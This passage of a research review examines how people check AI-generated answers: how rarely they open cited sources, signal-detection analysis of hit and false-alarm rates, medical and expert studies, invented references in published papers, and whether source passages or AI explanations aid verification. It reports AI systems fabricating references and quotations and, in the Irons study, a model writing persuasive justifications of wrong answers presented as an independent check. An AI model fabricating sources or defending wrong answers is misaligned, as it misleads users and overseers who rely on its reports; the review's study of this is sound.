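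The length of a source list is less informative. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine AI systems in July 2025 and repeated each question in new conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, which they suspect is a fixed setting. If so, the number of references is no guide to how much evidence exists. Rao and colleagues also found no sign that systems that cite more make fewer errors per citation. In one of their tests, GPT-5.1 cited 46 URLs per question and 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11 and 4.2% were dead.

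### Whether people open the sources

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent, throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits to result pages that had one.

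People in the study also clicked on ordinary search results less often when Google showed an Overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15%, and ended their browsing session more often, in 26% of visits compared with 16%. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. But Google doesn't show Overviews at random. Someone who wants a quick fact may be more likely to get an Overview and also less likely to need another page, and the wording of a query only partly reflects this. So the study doesn't show how much of the drop in clicks Overviews caused.

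The 1% is also approximate. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April by running the searches again, so some people may originally have seen a different Overview or none. They also counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, which were the only ones a desktop page showed until the user asked for more. Even if the true figure were several times higher, users would still not have opened a cited source in the great majority of visits.

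People check more often in experiments, but still not much. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine systems and judge how accurate the answers were, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time with every system. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Even so, the students' average satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students from one university are too few to establish a rate for anyone else, and mouse tracking doesn't capture everything a person looks at. But unlike most people using a chatbot, these students were explicitly told to judge accuracy.

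In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who were shown citations looked at one at least once, though they did so for only 9.8% of the answers. They looked more often when there were five citations than when there was one. People who looked also gave lower trust ratings, but the experiment can't show whether looking made them more doubtful or whether they looked because they already had doubts. Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on a page when it had references, but this difference faded after the first few answers.

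Opening the cited source can help users judge whether it supports an answer. In a 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with a button that opened the source. Participants who opened it accepted 58% of the answers when the source matched and 16% when it was unrelated. Six people are far too few to rely on the exact figures. The mismatched sources were also plainly unrelated, so they were much easier to catch than a page about the right case that gives a different date.

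Leaving a source unopened is often reasonable. If a check takes c minutes, and there is a probability p that the answer is wrong in a way the check would reveal, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where L is the cost of acting on the wrong answer, also in minutes. With a two-minute check and a 10% chance of such an error, the error would have to cost more than 20 minutes. In many searches, as with Thomson's chicken in the icebox, a mistake would cost less than that. The chance of a harmful error is also lower than the audits might suggest, because many answers that lack full support are still correct, as Oumi found.

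The Pew data don't measure what was at stake, so they can't be used to work out how many of the unopened sources people should have opened. The formula does show what people need to know when deciding whether to open a source. They can usually judge how much harm a mistake would do, but they learn little about p from a citation they haven't opened. Opening a few sources from time to time would give them some idea of how reliable a system is, if they let a bad result change their opinion. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who looked at a random link showed no significant loss of trust in the answers that followed, though there were few such cases.

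## How well people detect unsupported content

People seldom open cited sources, so an unsupported claim usually goes undetected unless the reader notices something wrong in the text itself. Measuring how well readers do this requires both a hit rate, which is the share of unsupported claims they flag as doubtful, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of supported claims they flag by mistake. Both are needed because a reader could get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

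### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a reader flags 60% of unsupported claims and 15% of supported ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the reader flags 180 of those and 105 of the other 700, so 63% of the flags are right. If only 50 are unsupported, the reader flags 30 of them and about 143 of the other 950, so only 17% of the flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

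where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

| Unsupported claims | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are unsupported | Reader's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 84% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 6% | 0.7% | 85% | 98.5% |

When 5% of claims are unsupported, someone who never flags anything is right about 95% of them. A reader who catches 60% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flags about 15% of the supported ones is right about only 84%. So a study that reports only accuracy can make a reader who catches most errors look worse than one who catches none.

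Real outputs cover this whole range. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 28.3% of 300 medical references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 matched no existing publication. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in only 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from generated clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. With the hit and false-alarm rates above, most doubts about the references would be correct, but a person checking the notes would raise about 17 false alarms for every error found. Asgari and colleagues also found omissions, at a rate of 3.45%, which neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate covers because an omission leaves no claim to flag.

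### When errors become rarer

A reader can raise the hit rate by becoming more suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, separates this effect from skill. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before flagging a claim. On the theory's standard assumptions, a reader who flags 60% of unsupported claims and 15% of supported ones could lower the criterion and flag 78% and 30% instead, with no change in sensitivity.

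A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should require more evidence before flagging a claim when errors are rare. If p is the share of claims that are unsupported, the reader should flag a claim only when its suspicious features are more than (1 − p)/p times as likely in an unsupported claim as in a supported one. This threshold is 2.3 when 30% of claims are unsupported and 19 when 5% are. At the sensitivity in the example, a reader who follows this rule flags about half of the unsupported claims in the first case and only 5% of them in the second. A careful reader can therefore miss nearly all rare errors by aiming for accuracy.

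The rule changes if one kind of mistake costs more than the other:

flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 5% of claims are unsupported and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1. The same reader would then flag 74% of the unsupported claims and 26% of the supported ones. Flagging this many claims can be sensible when a false alarm wastes only the minute it takes to open a source.

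People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and notes that earlier researchers documented it in visual search (looking for something in an image). It also warns that reviewers who have all seen the same low share of targets may make correlated errors, so a second reviewer adds less than an independent one would. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a related decline in detection the longer people watch for a rare signal.

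*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking a model's output can take more work as the model improves, because the remaining errors are harder for people to find. This is plausible, but the paper applies findings about inspectors to readers of generated text. The experiments on generated text below can't confirm it because they didn't vary how rare errors were. In most of them, errors were also much more common than in the output of a good current model, which probably kept participants more alert than usual.

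### Ordinary readers and invented answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers. The researchers had a September 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions and checked the answers by hand. They then prompted the model to write two false versions of each answer, a "minor" hallucination and a "major" one. For a question about the colour of the Sun seen from space, the genuine answer was white. The minor hallucination was pale violet, supposedly because there is no atmosphere, and the major one was neon green, supposedly a secret closely guarded by space agencies.

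Each person rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
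| Share detected, no warning | n/a | 25% | 48% |
| Share detected, with warning | n/a | 32% | 57% |

Without a warning, people missed three-quarters of the minor hallucinations and about half of the major ones. Nahar and colleagues describe this as at or below chance, but that comparison also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often people flagged genuine answers as false. Someone who flags 25% of false answers and 5% of true ones is doing much better than guessing. Participants recognised 72% of the genuine answers, but the other 28% weren't necessarily false alarms, because the rating scale had an undecided midpoint. The average ratings show more clearly that people could tell the three kinds of answer apart to some extent.

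The warning lowered ratings of the false answers but not of the genuine ones, so it seems to have made people more discerning rather than more suspicious overall. But the improvement was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of the minor hallucinations. The warning also had no significant effect on how often people chose to like or share an answer. It was often warranted in this experiment, where two-thirds of the answers were false, but people who see it beside hundreds of correct answers may learn to ignore it.

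When asked what made an answer seem hallucinated, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% mentioned errors of logic, and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. In another survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had come across hallucinations said that poor quality was the main sign. These clues work well for obvious errors, such as a neon green Sun, but are much less useful for detecting a wrong percentage in a sensible sentence, like the invented figures in the capercaillie summary.

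*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a study that recorded people's brain activity, suggests that spotting a hallucination involves retrieving memories and matching meanings. If so, people will mostly notice errors that conflict with something they already know. Most readers would therefore be more likely to notice an error about the Sun than one about how often pine martens raid nests.

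### Patients and medical advice

In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron (2026, *But it sounded confident*) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five didn't.

Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate for 58% of the inaccurate replies and 14% of the accurate ones, close to the imaginary reader's 60% and 15%. They accepted 23% of the inaccurate replies and were neutral about the rest. In this survey, 68% of their rejections were correct. If only 5% of the replies had been inaccurate, the same rates would have made about 18% of the rejections correct.

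Detection varied a lot between topics. For heartburn, 77% of participants rejected the inaccurate advice, compared with 42% for chest pain, where a delay could be fatal. One reply per topic is too few to show that people are generally worse at judging advice about emergencies, but detection can be good on average and still be poor on a topic where mistakes are dangerous.

Denecke and Gabarron also found no significant association between trust in the advice and age, prior use of chatbots for medical advice, or how well people thought they understood health information. They tested whether some people trusted the replies more overall, not whether some were better at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so the result does not rule out an effect of knowledge on detection. The researchers also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and did not randomise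 the order in which they presented the replies.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from a telemedicine forum and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians marked each generated answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. Across three experiments, 300 people without medical training judged a selection of answers. They rated low-accuracy generated answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and said they were about as likely to follow either.

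This is worrying, but the "low accuracy" group was broad. An answer was included if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some may have been vague or incomplete rather than plainly wrong. The doctors' replies were often terse and full of typing errors, and participants found the generated answers easier to understand. They also rated the high-accuracy generated answers significantly above the doctors' replies, which may mean they noticed some of the difference in accuracy.

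In one of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or a program had written each reply. They were right only about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment didn't measure how well people detect errors.

### Whether experts do better

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 messages from imaginary patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which are described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine and one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

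In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unchanged. Others edited a draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

The physicians' hit rate of about 33% is lower than the 58% that Denecke and Gabarron's untrained participants achieved, but the tasks were very different. Denecke and Gabarron's participants had to say whether each reply was accurate, which prompted them to look for mistakes. The physicians had to get through a pile of messages, as they would at work. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That would fit the prevalence effect, although the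 study had no comparison group with a different share of errors. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, since a physician may edit a sound draft for many reasons.

Training in how AI fails does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

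These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, some of the gap may be help the doctors missed rather than harm from believing a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, does describe evidence of harm from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with incorrect AI advice than without advice.

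Unlike these studies, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, gave the same task to people with different amounts of expertise. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
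|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still graded more than half of those images incorrectly. The suggestions were grades without explanations, so the radiologists made these mistakes even without persuasive prose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

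Expertise may help least when an error is very small. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o alter a single detail in correct medical answers, for example by changing patients "with" head injuries to patients "without" them. Three annotators with biomedical training judged a sample of the genuine and altered answers, with a retrieved passage to consult. Their majority verdict scored 53.3%, while guessing would score about 50%. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on the genuine and altered answers.

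This is close to a worst case, because Kwok and colleagues kept only the alterations that a language model had already chosen over the genuine answer. When the annotators later checked disputed cases against the full source document, they found that about 14% of the sampled alterations were unsupported additions rather than factual errors. A judge who knew everything about medicine might therefore have been marked wrong for accepting some of them. Still, changing "with" to "without" can reverse medical advice, and a doctor who remembers the general subject may not remember which way the finding went.

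People who supervise AI agents also seem to miss small errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people reviewing the recorded steps of an agent operating a computer missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

Experts do much better when they can compare an output with other evidence. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes can often rely on an audio recording or their own memory of the visit, which Biro's physicians did not have for their imaginary patients. According to the paper, omissions are particularly hard to spot.

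### Invented references in published papers

Outside experiments, the best-documented errors are references to works that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles, and from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers before or without journal review.

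Some references failed to match a known work even before people used language models, because of misread titles or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the failures above that earlier rate. By August 2025 this excess was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

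The increase came mostly from papers with a small share of invented references, rather than from a few papers full of them. This makes spot checks less useful. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented and a reviewer looks up five at random, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding it. A familiar name doesn't show that a reference is real, either. When names in invented references matched real people, those people had published 69% more than researchers credited in comparable genuine references.

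Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references got past arXiv moderators and journal review. The moderators do not systematically examine reference lists, but they rejected a disproportionate share of the papers with invented references. About 79% of the invented references still appeared on the site. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85% of the invented references in the preprints remained. This comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so editors and reviewers may have stopped more invented references than it suggests.

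*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of invalid references than Zhao and colleagues did. It examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security venues between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, about 0.03% of all the references. These appeared in 604 papers, and the share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. The rate of invalid references is lower than Zhao and colleagues' partly because the study includes years before language models were in wide use, and partly because it counts only confirmed cases.

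Many of these errors got through because nobody looked for them. Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, with 94 valid replies. Among reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 42% of authors admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. The survey is too small to give precise rates for the whole profession, but it helps explain how a fake title that a search could expose ends up in print. The 85% survival rate therefore reflects both how little people check and how well they detect errors when they do.

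Searching for the title is also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Someone who looks up an invented title may find it listed and conclude that the work exists, when it is listed only because an earlier author cited it without checking.

### Courts, official reports and the press

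Professionals whose work depends on accurate sources have also let invented material through. Zhao and colleagues cite news reports of such cases, including one from April 2026 in which a leading law firm acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. Others describe fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health, and a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes two more cases. The *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter covering AI lost their job after publishing quotations that a model had made up.

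These cases prove that invented material can get past skilled people whose reputations are at stake. They can't show how often it does. A detection rate needs two numbers:

detection rate = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

Court cases and press reports include only some of the errors that people catch. They leave out errors that lawyers removed before filing, as well as invented cases that nobody has noticed. A growing list of court cases could therefore mean that lawyers are making more errors, that more lawyers are using language models, or that judges and opponents are checking more carefully. Audits of scientific papers find errors that authors and reviewers missed, but they can't count the invented references that authors deleted from their drafts.

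Surveys of users have the same limitation. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of respondents said that they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. The 18% may have used models that made no mistakes or failed to notice any. One unsure respondent acknowledged the second possibility: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

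### How distrust and missed errors coexist

Some evidence suggests that people are not so easily misled. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment rated hallucinations below genuine answers, and Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected inaccurate advice four times as often as accurate advice. Many people also say they distrust AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that only 44% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice, even after learning that it was more accurate. It also reports that highly trained experts do this most.

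The psychologist Hugo Mercier argued in 2020 that people are generally hard to deceive because they judge a speaker's competence and motives before accepting a claim. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human speakers but not for language models, which can sound fluent and confident without risking a reputation. On this view, readers are as careful as before, but the clues they rely on are less reliable when the source is a language model.

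General distrust also doesn't help a reader identify which claims are wrong, even if the reader correctly believes that one in ten is. In signal detection terms, distrust may lower the reader's criterion, so that they flag more claims, whether right or wrong, but it does not increase their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the two apart. A highly sceptical expert may reject good advice as well as bad, so studies in which people override algorithms need not conflict with studies in which people follow algorithms' mistakes.

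People may also doubt an answer but use it without checking it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments with faulty AI advice, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 62% of 115 respondents were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated medical information, but 78% had never discussed such information with a health professional. Some of that 78% may have checked it in other ways or had nothing to discuss. At work, people may not check because errors have no consequences for them. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

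Readers can do better than chance and still miss most errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, people scored about 0.59 for discrimination, where guessing gives 0.5. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a reader with that score who wrongly flagged 15% of right answers would catch only about 24% of wrong ones.

The number of errors that get through also depends on how much text people produce:

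errors that get through = number of claims × p × (1 − H)

*Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while the number of applications triples, so that it approves one and a half times as many harmful applications. Similarly, if a better model halves the share of unsupported claims but people use it to write three times as much, readers who still catch 60% of unsupported claims will miss 50% more of them. If readers also become less watchful because unsupported claims are rarer, and catch only 50%, the increase is about 88%.

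## Which aids help people check an output

Readers miss fewer errors when they can compare an output with evidence, such as the passage a claim came from. Other aids give a verdict instead, such as an AI-generated explanation of why an answer is right. A verdict is quicker to read than evidence, but people who rely on it repeat its mistakes. Warnings, hedges and coloured highlighting can suggest how much to doubt an answer, but they don't give readers evidence to check it against.

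### Making an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer. Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a way out, and an AI system answers yes. With only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which can be much quicker than searching for a path.

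When answers are this easy to check, a person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, even if the system is usually wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, and does the task alone otherwise, the two together are right

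0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

of the time.

An explanation can make one question easier to check but not another. A path drawn to an exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest one. To prove that, the system would have to draw the shortest path to every exit. A passage stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace if the reader trusts the source. A few highlighted words of praise in a film review aren't enough to confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may have ended by calling the film terrible.

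Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. None of the explanations in the other 24 tasks clearly had this benefit. This pattern fits their theory but is a weak test of it, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Several of the 24 tasks also asked for predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody can verify in advance.

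*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 people in total, that measured overreliance, or how often people accepted an AI's wrong suggestion. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer.

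In small mazes, drawing the suggested path made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve the maze just as easily themselves. It made no clear difference in medium mazes, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones (50 squares by 50). Writing the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. At least some overreliance is therefore a choice to avoid effort, and making outputs easier to check can change that choice.

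In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But with the blue line, people didn't have to find the errors themselves, and the line was reliable only because the researchers knew where the walls were. Every wrong path in these experiments also crossed a wall that people could see. Readers can't see that a percentage in a summary is wrong just by looking at it, so they need the source.

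### Source passages and AI explanations

The two summaries of the capercaillie article, one accurate and one deliberately wrong, come from an experiment that compared three ways of supplying such evidence. Irons and colleagues had 162 people in the United States check answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. The answers covered the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the rest had a language model's explanation of the answer.

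| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived, approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (derived, approximate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

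The three groups were about equally accurate overall, and the differences were not statistically significant. But they made different mistakes, as the acceptance rates show. An ideal checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. If r is the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they accepted, then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w
accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

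Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

w = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60%. The same calculation gives 26% for the full article and 19% for the paragraphs. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

In Irons and colleagues' own analysis of the wrong answers, the explanation group was much less accurate than the other two groups, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the article group and 1.78 compared with the paragraph group. The derived rates put the three groups in the same order.

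If people checked 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, at these rates they would accept about 18 of the wrong answers with explanations, eight with the full article and six with the paragraphs. Overall accuracy could hide this difference even more if errors were rarer. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would still accept three in five wrong answers, yet it would have the highest accuracy, at about 95%, compared with 90% for the article and 84% for the paragraphs.

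Explanations were also less efficient than they seem. People judged an answer fastest with an explanation, but they caught so few errors that each one took about three and a half minutes of checking to find. The full article took about the same time per error, and the paragraphs about two and a quarter minutes. (The recorded times cover only correct judgements, so these figures are rough too.)

The paragraphs had their own drawback, since people who used them rejected about one right answer in six. The retrieval program looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer, and three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a long answer. Readers who find no support in them can't tell whether the answer is wrong or the relevant sentence is elsewhere. Irons and colleagues suggest that these readers may have tended to reject the answer.

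This fits another result from the same study, reported as exploratory. For short answers, such as a location, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. Those given paragraphs fell in between, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the article group. Paragraphs therefore seem a good default for checking a single fact, but checking a summary of a whole study may require the full article.

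The way the researchers produced the explanations limits what we can conclude from the 60%. Their prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the same model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote both. Participants therefore had good reason to take the explanation for an independent check, when it was usually a defence of the answer.

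The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would do with a model told to look for errors. It does resemble a chatbot explaining an answer it has already given, because that explanation also follows from the answer.

The explanations seem to have worked by making the answers look more reliable. People who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more. Across all participants, people who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), while trust in the aid was almost unrelated to acceptance.

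Irons and colleagues also excluded and replaced participants who had hardly opened the aid, so their results show how each aid affects people who use it but not how many people would use it.

### When an explanation is convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had earlier found the same weakness when nobody had told the model to slant its explanations. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible, and half were false. For each claim, GPT-3.5 was given ten Wikipedia passages and produced a verdict with an explanation. About 78% of its verdicts were correct.

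The researchers gave one group the passages, a second the explanation, a third both, and a fourth neither. A fifth group saw two explanations that the researchers had asked the model to write, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
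| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with an explanation, 73% with the passages, and 59% with neither. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. On the claims the model got wrong, however, people did worse with the explanation than with no help.

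The 74% is also lower than the model's own 78%, so people would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. In Fok and Weld's terms, the explanations did not help people recognise which verdicts were right.

These figures also show why explanations may look better as models improve. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would beat passages on average whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time:

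0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q), which holds when q > 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 0.70

Here q is the share of the model's verdicts that are right. A current model would probably be well above that on claims like these. But someone checking outputs to find errors cares mostly about the right-hand column, where a higher q makes no difference.

When people saw arguments for both sides instead of a single verdict, they did much better where that verdict had been wrong. They did worse where it had been right, because they now had to choose between two persuasive texts. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the model wrote that he ranks third in the supporting explanation and, correctly, fifth in the opposing one. Both explanations cited Wikipedia, and a reader without the passages couldn't tell which one matched it. People most often chose the side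 that seemed more convincing.

Adding passages to an explanation did not solve the problem either. Where the model was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. But having the explanation as well as the passages saved people no time. An explanation may also influence people before they form their own view, in which case it would be better to show the evidence first. Si and colleagues did not test that order.

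People who overruled a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. When the explanation was the only aid people had, about 41% of their reasons for rejecting a wrong one cited contradictions of this sort.

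### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much contradictions help people check answers and compared explanations against links to sources. In August 2024, 308 people in the United States each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a supposed AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, links to three web pages, both or neither.

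| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

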